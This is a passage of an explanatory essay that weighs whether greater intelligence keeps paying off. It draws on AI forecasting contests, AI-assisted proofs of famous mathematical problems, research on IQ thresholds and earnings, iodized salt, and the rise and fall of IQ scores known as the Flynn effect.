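People and machines may also tie because they copy from the same source. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's test, come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, a system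 that repeated the price would look like an excellent forecaster.

The institute acknowledges another weakness in the comparison. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the finding of parity and reports that, in a small sample of work for clients, AI had not matched its superforecasters. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professionals held over AI, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

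Forecasting bots still make mistakes that look fixable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, mentions that some bots can't open certain web pages and others misapply probability. Bots with such faults are unlikely to be at the limit of what anyone could know. Their main strength is the amount of work they can do. One of Preseen's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the forecaster a week.

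Bots are also less reliable on some of the questions that matter most for decisions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones about a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026. By then, experts still considered AI weaker than superforecasters on conditional questions, though they expected it to improve gradually.

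By December 2026, AI had caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them, so the prediction still stood. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it is less secure. They expected AI to gain little because people were near the limit, but two teams that disagree so often can't both be making the best use of everything known. Future contests may be harder to interpret because human forecasters already use AI for research, so better AI could raise both sides' scores and leave the gap unchanged.

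### How small advantages accumulate

The prediction also depends on what counts as "meaningfully" better. The gambler who knew that the chance of rain was 70 percent, when the odds implied 60, could typically multiply their money almost ninefold in 100 bets by staking a quarter of it each time. That share comes from a formula that the physicist John Kelly worked out in 1956 for making money grow fastest in the long run. If p is the true probability and q is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens, the share is

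(p − q) / (1 − q) = (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

If the event happens, a gambler who stakes a quarter of their money ends up with 7/6 of what they had. If it doesn't, they keep three quarters. The typical growth per bet is therefore

(7/6)^0.7 × (3/4)^0.3 ≈ 1.022

or about 2 percent. Growth shrinks quickly as the advantage does. If the true chance were 65 percent, the advantage would be half as large, but growth would fall to about a quarter, or 0.5 percent per bet. It would take about 400 bets to do what 100 did before.

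Metaculus's score measures the same thing as the gambler's growth, so the gambler's example helps interpret the tie between bots and professionals. A forecaster who always correctly says 70 percent would beat one who always says 60 percent by an average of 2.2 points per question, which is well within the spring contest's margin of error of 3.6 points. A contest of that size could easily end in a statistical tie even if one side had an advantage as large as the gambler's.

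Some AI forecasters have made money on real markets. The startup FutureSearch earned 6 percent from June to early September 2026 on a portfolio that began at $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would take about 500 bets at 2.2 percent growth each, or between two and three a day. That record is partly a product of selection, since it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and people hear much less about those who lost their $35. FutureSearch's modest return may be more typical, because the number of people willing to bet at a wrong price usually limits how much money can be bet profitably.

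Compounding requires many separate bets and stakes that can grow with the winnings. Insurers and lenders are in roughly this position. In a hospital, the benefits of better judgement add up but don't compound. If it saves one more patient in every hundred, it saves ten more in a thousand. A president who has to decide once whether to go to war gets much less from the difference between 60 and 70 percent, unless it changes the decision.

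### Old problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because chance doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. If the best mathematicians fail to solve a problem for decades and then someone solves it, the earlier mathematicians' reasoning was evidently not the best possible.

In June 2026 the best AI model solved six out of ten previously unseen problems in a demanding test called First Proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in Nature, reported that this was below the standard of top mathematicians. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. Roughly, it means that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. According to the Hindustan Times article *The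 Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050.

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar but simpler problem. That method depends on a step from calculus that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes seeing how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and then choosing the full setting where they would be tried. A long chain of mathematical transformations would replace the missing step, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge writes that dozens of contributions like this left him in awe, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

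He also admits that he isn't yet an expert on the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable. The version for the proof-checking system Lean was 17.4 million lines long, which seemed too much for any human mind to hold. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, so more than 99 percent of the original length was unnecessary.

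Other results come more from the amount of thinking. In September OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Their combined working time would be a century of nonstop work for a single agent. la diaria's *Ernesto Sábato, la inteligencia artificial y la matemática* (2026) reports that specialists believe the 166-page proof is correct but that nobody has fully understood it. The mathematician James Maynard said that for now we learn little from it.

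Wide reading also accounts for some of the success. Before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had tried to prove that at least a certain share of the points it concerns lie where Riemann expected. The highest share they had proved was 41.6 percent. Claude raised it to 67.2 percent, largely by combining two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000, according to Anthropic. People had written all of these papers, but nobody had combined them this way.

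Anthropic posted a proof on December 2 that is only five pages long, so length and breadth explain less about it. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns rules that move every point of a space in a regular (linear) way. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex-number coordinates, every such rule leaves some line through the origin in place, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every such rule in a Hilbert space keeps some smaller region, such as a line or a plane, within itself.

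Claude found a rule that leaves no such region. It built the rule step by step from rules on larger and larger finite spaces, linking the copies with very small disturbances, and showed that any region left in place would lead to a contradiction. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) recounts that Claude started from an OpenAI draft about a weaker problem, which it read on November 5, and had the proof by November 14. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check in which the proof passed three separate checking programs and the formal statement matched the famous question.

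Mathematicians can read a five-page argument, so the hard part for them was finding it. This is the best evidence among these results that AI had an insight that people lacked, but a short proof can still take an enormous search to find. To show that the AI reached a higher level of thought, someone would have to show that ordinary mathematicians would never have found the proof, no matter how many worked on it or for how long, and nobody can run that experiment. Few mathematicians work full time on famous problems, because years of failure can end a career, so even 167 years without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis represents less effort than it seems.

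The results are little evidence against Chollet's claim about minds. Claude learned from far more mathematical writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its success doesn't show that it learns more efficiently than a person. The results are stronger evidence against his claim about tools, because mathematicians already had libraries, computers and one another, and these had not been enough. Chollet's defenders can answer that Claude is also a tool, and that Alpöge used it. But if every machine people build counts as one of their tools, no machine could ever show that people with tools fall short of the best possible reasoning.

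## Do the most able people do better, or does the benefit level off?

Researchers can follow people for decades to see whether the most able do better. Many people think IQ stops mattering above about 120, a score roughly one person in eleven exceeds. The idea is best known from research on creativity. According to *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, it started from the claim that high intelligence is necessary for high creativity but not sufficient, so above the threshold other qualities determine how creative someone is.

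Whether a threshold appears depends on what researchers count as creativity. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, summarise a 2013 study by Jauk and colleagues, which found that the number of ideas people produced hardly rose once IQ passed 85, and the originality of those ideas hardly rose once IQ passed 100. The study found no threshold for creative achievement in real life.

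### The search for a threshold

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) made the broadest search for a point where the benefit levels off, in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They used four studies that had followed representative groups in the United States and Britain, 48,558 people in all, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Depending on the outcome, a straight-line relationship with ability accounted for between 0.2 and about 26 percent of the differences between people. Letting the line curve added only 0.1 percentage points on average. They found no score above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that high ability did harm.

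The higher a plateau began, the harder it would be to detect, because fewer people would score above it. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and a straight line accounts for a quarter of the differences in some outcome. If the benefit stopped completely at IQ 100, a line with a bend in the right place would account for another 9 percentage points. The bend would add only about 0.7 points if the benefit stopped at 120, and 0.14 if it stopped at 130. The small average bend is therefore strong evidence against a threshold at 100 and fair evidence against one at 120, at least for outcomes that depend heavily on ability, but it provides little evidence about the top 2 percent.

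Some outcomes are also hard to compare across levels of ability. Czerwinski (2025) warns that psychological questionnaires may not measure the same thing in people of different intelligence, which could make a linear relationship look curved or a curved one look linear.

### Inside the top 1 percent

Ordinary tests are poor at telling very able people apart because they have too few difficult questions. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, avoided this problem by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people about four years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, point out that by 17 or 18 nearly all of these children would have scored near the maximum, so the test would no longer have shown the differences between them.

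Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into four groups by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top group were more likely than those in the bottom group to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent. If the participants were evenly spread through the top 1 percent, the top and bottom groups differed by only about 11 IQ points on average.

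The project and a similar one at Duke University also followed 579 people whose mathematical or verbal scores at 13 had put them in the top 1 in 10,000. In the first project 44 percent earned doctorates, and in the second 37 percent did, compared with under 2 percent of the general population. Respectively, 15 and 9 percent held patents, compared with about 1 percent of the general population. Exceptional ability made these achievements much more likely, but most of the group had no doctorate, and most had no patent.

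Children enter a talent search because a parent or teacher puts them forward, and the projects gave some of them special teaching, so comparing them with the general population is less informative. This affects the comparison within the top 1 percent less, because the lowest scorers came through the same search, though the highest scorers may have received more encouragement afterwards. Better universities don't seem to explain the gap, since Lubinski and Benbow report similar differences between people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing.

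These results are strong evidence against a complete plateau at an IQ of 120 or 135. They don't rule out diminishing returns, because IQ points reflect people's ranks rather than amounts of reasoning ability.

### The Swedish earnings plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men around the age of 40 with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Yet they earned about twice as much as the next 2 percent (Linköping University, 2023).

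This finding describes how able the highest earners are, not how much the most able people earn. Suppose 100 workers in a town of 1,000 are very able. The highest pay band contains 5 of them and 9 other people, and the band below contains 20 of them and 36 others. A very able worker is five times as likely as anyone else to reach either band, so ability pays well. But very able workers make up 36 percent of both bands, so average ability looks the same in both. Ability helps people reach the upper bands, but other factors determine which of them reach the top one.

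That something could be luck, family connections or rank, since a chief executive can earn several times as much as an almost equally able deputy. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which luck produces even the slight dip at the top. Simulated people attempt a series of tasks, and each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled people are rare and succeed most of the time anyway, so a lucky start adds little. Moderately skilled people are common, and a few of them get lucky early, which makes their later successes more likely. These few outnumber the very skilled among the most successful people.

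The Swedish test may also fail to distinguish between the most able men. It gives scores from 1 to 9, and Wash Park Prophet (2023) calculates that about 15 percent of the sample scored 8 or 9. A man in the top 1 in 10,000 therefore gets the same 9 as many men who are merely bright. This is probably not the main explanation, because an average of one standard deviation above the mean is well below the top of the scale. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) replaced the nine-point scale of a similar Finnish military test with a much finer one and got almost the same curve.

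The Finnish curve has no plateau. It closely resembles the Swedish one for the lower 90 percent of earners, then gets steeper. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. They found nearly the same pattern in Finland and Norway, as Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports. The top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middling earnings. The slope was steepest near the top, both when they compared scores across earnings levels and when they compared earnings across scores.

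Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. Future top earners there may have made less effort on the test, or company owners may have taken their income as dividends, which a study of wages would miss. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) gives some support to the second explanation. Among about 1.2 million Swedish men, those one standard deviation higher in ability earned about 20 percent more from work and had a reported 60 percent more income from capital, although the coefficient for capital income, 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, converts to 75 percent. However, Terviö found that leaving out income from the men's own businesses made little difference in Finland.

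The Swedish plateau may therefore be specific to that country's wages, or even to one dataset. In all three countries, very high pay is a weak sign of very high ability. Even in Finland, only 29 percent of the top 1 percent of earners had the highest score on the nine-point scale.

### Brothers and iodine

All these studies compare people who differ in more than ability. Able children tend to have richer and better-educated parents, who might have helped them succeed anyway. Bastani and colleagues tested this by comparing brothers. Among brothers, the link between ability and earnings was about a fifth weaker, and the link with capital income was about two fifths weaker. Family background therefore explains less than half of the advantage. Brothers can still differ in health or ambition, so the rest may not all be due to ability.

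Much of the advantage comes through schooling. When Bastani and colleagues compared men with similar education, more than half of the link between ability and earnings disappeared. Hauser found, using a long-running study of people from Wisconsin, that IQ had little influence on earnings or job performance among people with equal schooling. Ability still matters, because it helps people get through school. But these findings don't show whether employers are paying for what graduates can do or for the certificate.

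Stronger evidence comes from changes in ability that people did not choose. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a shortage during pregnancy can permanently damage a child's brain. In parts of the United States, the soil and water contain very little iodine. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began to sell iodized salt nationwide. As a result, children born a few years apart in iodine-poor places had very different supplies of iodine in the womb, while the supply in iodine-rich places changed little.

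In a 2017 study, the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used this contrast to estimate that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. They had no test scores for individual recruits in the Second World War, so they inferred the gain from how many men the army assigned to its air forces, which took higher scorers. In 2020, Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues used a similar comparison to study earnings and found that iodization raised income by 11 percent. Most of the gain was among young women, and some of it came from more people having jobs.

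The 11 percent and the 15 points describe different groups, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the value of an IQ point. Thyroid hormones also affect energy and growth, so some of the extra income may have nothing to do with reasoning. Still, nobody in these cohorts chose their iodine supply, and few could have known about it, so ambition and careful parenting can't easily explain the result.

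The iodine studies show that preventing brain damage improves people's outcomes. They can't show whether raising a healthy person's IQ from 130 to 145 would do the same, and no comparable experiment exists at that level.

### Private gains and gains to society

If a medical school admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores, an applicant who moves up from 101st place to 100th gains a career in medicine, and someone else loses one. Patients gain only the difference in skill between the two. In every study of individual incomes, one person's gain may likewise be partly another's loss. Even the iodine comparison measures how much one group gained relative to another, and part of that gain could have come from jobs that would otherwise have gone to older workers.

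Pay can rise without any rise in ability, as it did in Swedish finance. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, examined Swedish records that include military test scores. They found that the wage advantage of people in finance had surged, although these workers were no more talented than before, either on average or at the top. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the workers were capturing growing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to keep them in their jobs. A researcher who used wages to measure what talent contributes would have wrongly found a large increase in finance.

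For inventors and scientists, the error is probably in the opposite direction, with income understating the value of their work. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value they created, and most of the rest went to consumers. More able people are also much more likely to be inventors. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median. If most of the value of an invention goes to other people, a plateau in inventors' own incomes would be very weak evidence that the benefit of intelligence to society also levels off.

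Some estimates of these wider gains are far too high. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats a calculation that about 100 scientists saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin, the measles vaccine and the chlorination of water. That calculation credits each scientist with every life the discovery ever saved. If someone else would have made the discovery five years later, the scientist's contribution is the lives saved in those five years, which can still be an enormous number.

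The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that a nation's average IQ matters much more for its people than their own IQs do. Able colleagues, voters and officials could well benefit everyone around them. But comparisons between countries are weak evidence for this, because richer countries can pay for nutrition and schooling that raise test scores.

### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from people, whose brains are similar in design and size, so it may not be a good guide to the effects of much greater intelligence. For example, knowing only how clever chimpanzees fare among other chimpanzees would have given someone little reason to expect that humans would develop farming or writing.

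A straight line within a narrow range is compatible with almost anything outside it. Imagine a scale of ability on which the least able person in a study scores 1 and the most able scores 2, and suppose that results follow the formula

result = 100 × (1 − e^(−ability/20))

This curve never rises above 100. The least able person achieves 4.9 and the most able 9.5. Someone halfway between them achieves 7.23, while a straight line would predict 7.20, a difference too small for any survey to detect. For a machine with an ability of 40, the straight line predicts 186, but the curve gives 86. So Brown and colleagues could be right that the line is straight for people, and a machine's results could still level off.

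Earnings are an especially poor guide to the effects of intelligence beyond the human range. Employers design jobs around what people can do, so no company has a job for someone who can read every paper in a field in a morning. A surgeon's pay also depends on how many others can do the same operation, so it would change greatly if machines could do it too.

A flat line can mislead just as badly. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Every mathematician who had tried since 1859 had failed, however able they were, so a graph of their ability against their success would have been flat until the month of the proof.

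## How far did IQ scores rise, and did people become more intelligent?

The studies of earnings, patents and doctorates compared people within one generation. Comparing generations could show what happens when a whole population becomes better at reasoning, because average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. In several rich countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. Whether this means people have reached a ceiling depends on what the tests were measuring while scores rose.

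### Two ways to measure the rise

Average IQ stays near 100 because test publishers keep resetting it. Every decade or two, they revise their tests, give the new version to a fresh reference sample and set that sample's average to 100. If people have improved since the last version, scoring 100 takes a better performance than before. Researchers can measure the improvement by giving the same people both versions. If a group averages 100 on the new version and 106 on one from twenty years earlier, performance has risen by 3 points a decade. In 1984 Flynn used such comparisons to show that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978.

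The size of the rise can affect whether a defendant in the US is executed. The Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, and an old test can make a defendant seem more able than a current test would. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) explain in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that professional guidelines therefore call for subtracting 0.3 points from the score for each year since the test's reference sample took it.

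The other method is to give one unchanged test to successive generations, as Norway's armed forces have done with young men every year since 1954. This avoids a problem with comparing versions of a test, since a revision may make the questions easier or harder. But it works only if each generation's sample is equally representative.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on the same children, 1,187 twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area who took three successive versions of a well-known children's test between 1957 and 1999. Among children of the same age who took the same version, those born ten years later scored 3.1 points higher. Switching to newer versions lowered scores by nearly 11 points in total, or about 2.6 points a decade over the 42 years in which the three versions came out. The two methods have different sources of error, so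 their rough agreement makes it unlikely that a badly drawn sample or a careless revision produced the rise.

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores on complete IQ tests rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or about 29 points over the period. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, rose fastest, at 0.41 points a year. In a typical question, known as a matrix, the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and chooses the shape that completes the pattern. Scores for crystallized intelligence, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, rose about half as fast, at 0.21 points a year. Adults gained more than children. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance* reports smaller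 gains in Europe around the Second World War and a marked slowdown in recent decades.

According to Science Norway, the trend implies that an average person from 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough for a doctor to diagnose a mild intellectual disability. Flynn thought it absurd to believe that people who ran farms and businesses and had no trouble following the rules of baseball were intellectually disabled. So either the tests exaggerated the rise in intelligence, or they measured something narrower.

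### Where the rise has stopped

Early signs that the rise in scores was ending came from the Nordic countries, which have tested nearly all their young men for decades. Teasdale and Owen found that gains among Danish men slowed between 1988 and 1998. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, Danish scores began to fall in the early 2000s and Finnish scores after 1997. In Norway, scores peaked among men born around 1975.

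Some researchers suspected that the fall in scores had a genetic cause. They argued that if less able parents have more children, each generation will inherit slightly less ability, and that better schools and health care may have hidden this decline until they stopped raising scores. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea by comparing brothers among Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Being born later doesn't give a younger brother worse genes, so a genetic decline should show up between families but not within them.

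Both the rise and the fall in Norwegian scores appeared within families. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) report that their simpler analysis found a smaller decline between brothers than between families. The two declines matched after they adjusted for changes in how birth order affected scores, for the tendency of a high scorer's brother to score closer to average, and for a growing number of missing scores among men whose brothers had scored low. The decline within families appears with or without these adjustments, which affect only its size. They also found no sign that less able men were having more children. Genes can't explain much of the Norwegian reversal, though comparing brothers doesn't identify the cause.

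American evidence is less consistent. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) analysed the answers of 394,378 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. After the researchers allowed for education and gender, scores at a given age fell by an average of 0.023 standard deviations a year, or about 3.4 IQ points a decade. Scores for continuing a series of letters or numbers fell by nearly 3 points a decade, and scores for matrices by about 2. Verbal reasoning changed little. Scores for picturing a solid object after rotation rose by about 2 points a decade between 2011 and 2018. Since the participants were volunteers, some of the overall decline may reflect a change in who visited the website.

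A smaller, more closely supervised study suggests the opposite. Winter and colleagues used data on 186 Americans aged 16 to 90 who took both the 2008 and the 2024 versions of the leading adult test, about a month apart on average. The testers varied the order so that practice would not favor either version. Performance had risen by 1.2 points a decade, less than half the traditional rate. Because scores on the two versions were closely related, the margin of error is only about half a point a decade, assuming that the revision itself did not change the test's difficulty. It is therefore unclear whether American adults' scores are still rising, but they are probably not rising as fast as they used to.

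The German samples are larger and more representative. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 students, most of them about 15 years old. They had 14 minutes to solve 16 puzzles by working out the rule behind each sequence of shapes. Performance fell by 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade. Most of the fall came before 2018, too early for the pandemic to explain it.

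Elsewhere scores have kept rising. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that Austrians improved on all six parts of an IQ test between 2005 and 2018, although the 2005 sample wasn't representative of the population. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* reports that, among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022, the skills used to direct attention and hold information in mind changed in different ways. Winter and colleagues also mention research suggesting that scores may still be rising in poorer countries while they fall in richer ones.

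### What could have caused it

Each proposed cause of the rise implies a different way for it to end. Better nutrition and medical care should most help people who had lacked them, as iodized salt did in iodine-poor parts of the United States. The gains would be largest among low scorers and would end once few people were malnourished or untreated. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, cite studies in which low scorers gained nearly twice as much as high scorers. They also point out that Finland and Denmark, where scores fell early, are among the richest countries. This is good evidence that health was part of the cause. But it doesn't explain why scores in these countries fell, since they should only level off once everyone has benefited.

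Smaller families may have allowed parents to spend more time with each child. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites Norwegian research in which the decline of large families explained part of the rise. These gains would end when families stopped shrinking. Changes in family size can't explain the trends that Bratsberg and Rogeberg found, because brothers usually grow up in a family of the same size.

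Longer schooling would raise scores until nearly everyone stayed in education to the end of their teens. After that, scores would depend on what schools taught. If teachers replaced mental arithmetic practice with lessons on mathematical ideas, for example, arithmetic scores could fall while students learned as much as before.

Employers may influence scores too. CEPR's *Economic incentives help explain longstanding puzzle cognitive science* reports that logical reasoning improved and vocabulary declined among Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975. Better health should have raised both. The paper suggests that the labor market came to reward reasoning more, relative to knowledge, and that families and schools responded. On this account, the rise has no natural end point, and each skill rises or falls with demand.

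Flynn thought scores rose because modern life taught people new habits of thought. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia with little or no schooling. When he asked what several objects had in common, many described how someone would use them together instead of naming a category. He also told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that a certain place was in the far north. When he asked what color the bears there were, a typical answer was that the speaker had never been there and couldn't say. The villagers reasoned well about things they knew but saw no point in reasoning about things they had never seen.

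People who have spent years at school, and perhaps in an office or laboratory, are used to such questions. If these habits caused the rise, scores should have risen a lot on matrix puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, but only a little on vocabulary and general knowledge. Most of the evidence fits this pattern. The gains should end once nearly everyone has these habits, and could reverse if people used them less in daily life.

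*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* lists many other possible causes, including less lead in the blood, less infectious disease and more experience of taking tests. Several causes probably worked together, since no single one explains why some skills rose, some fell and some did both. The comparison of brothers favors causes that can change within a few years and affect a younger brother but not an older one, such as schooling, technology and employers' demands.

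### When a higher score means greater ability

A test can compare the ability of two generations only if it relates to ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Suppose an IQ test has two parts, matrices and questions about words. In the first generation, the scores depend on ability as follows:

matrices = 20 + 4 × ability

words = 20 + 2 × ability

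Ability here means the number of standard deviations above that generation's average, so the average person scores 20 on each part. The loadings, 4 and 2, express how strongly each part depends on ability. If average ability rises by half a standard deviation in the next generation, the average scores rise to 22 and 21, and the total rises by 3 points.

Now suppose that ability stays the same, but schools start to use puzzles that resemble the matrices. Everyone gets 3 more points on that part, whatever their ability, and the equation for matrices becomes

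matrices = 23 + 4 × ability

The average scores are now 23 and 20. The total has again risen by 3 points, so the IQ gain is the same. But someone from the second generation now scores 3 points higher on matrices than an equally able person from the first, so the test has lost its measurement invariance.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate the equations from how people's scores on the different parts vary together, then check whether the same equations fit both generations. Gains of 2 points on one part and 1 on the other pass the check because they match the loadings, while gains of 3 and 0 fail.

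Ability may have risen even if the check fails. Average scores of 23 and 20 would also appear if ability had risen by three quarters of a standard deviation but the words part had become 1.5 points harder because some of its words had gone out of use. The check can also pass without any rise in ability. If schools taught both kinds of question and so added 2 points to one part and 1 to the other, the scores would look exactly as if ability had risen. Real tests have more parts, which makes it easier to identify the one that has changed but doesn't remove either problem.

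In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues checked five sets of data to see whether the tests worked the same way for different generations. They rejected measurement invariance in all five, though only some parts of each test had changed. Such changes can also create a false decline. In 2015 researchers reported that French adults had lost 3.8 IQ points between 1999 and 2009. Andrzejewski and colleagues recount that a later analysis attributed the drop to questions that worked differently for the two groups and found no evidence that ability had fallen.

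Norway's conscript test seems to have the same fault. Its three parts, on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematics, have used the same questions since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from the matrices, while the later fall came mainly from the other two parts. They attribute neither the rise nor the fall to a change in general mental ability.

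The fall has ordinary explanations. Some words in a test from the 1950s are now old-fashioned, and people who rely on digital devices do fewer calculations themselves. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary by RiotIQ, which sells IQ tests, states that arithmetic scores are now lower than in 1957.

These findings also change how we should interpret the comparison between brothers, which used scores from the same test. If a word gradually goes out of use, a younger brother will find it harder than the older one did, even if the two are equally intelligent. Bratsberg and Rogeberg were right that the cause was environmental, but the environment may have changed the difficulty of the questions rather than the brothers' intelligence.

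The German decline is harder to dismiss because that test passed the check, so Oberleiter and colleagues interpret the fall as a real loss of ability. Some doubt remains because the students of 2012 worked on paper and the later ones on computers, and most of the fall came between the paper test and the first computer test. The check would have detected a change that affected some puzzles more than others, but it could have missed one that made all of them harder in the same way. The result is still some of the best evidence that a reasoning skill has declined, although it concerns only one kind of puzzle.

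### Did general intelligence rise?

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that the gains were "hollow" because they didn't reflect a rise in g, the general factor. If only g had risen, scores on each part of a test should have risen in proportion to that part's g loading, as with the gains of 2 points and 1 point in the example.

Giangrande and colleagues tested this on eleven parts of the children's test, and eight departed from the expected proportions. Arranging pictures into a story and matching symbols to numbers at speed each improved by about 3 IQ points a decade more than expected from the general gain. Vocabulary improved by about 3 points a decade less than expected, and the researchers found no clear gain when they analysed it separately. These departures are as large as the average gain.

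They did find that general ability rose by 3.1 points a decade. However, a model with a single general factor fit the children's scores poorly. It scored about 0.62 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The departures are therefore good evidence that g alone didn't drive the rise, but the figure for general ability is much less secure.

Other researchers have asked whether the links between mental skills have weakened. Oberleiter and colleagues explain the idea with a decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in all ten events. If one of them starts to train mainly for the javelin, the total score may rise for a while, but the javelin result becomes a worse guide to the other nine. Eventually the losses in those events outweigh the javelin gains, and the total falls. If modern life rewards specialists, something similar could happen between generations,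 and average IQ could rise and then fall without anyone becoming less talented.

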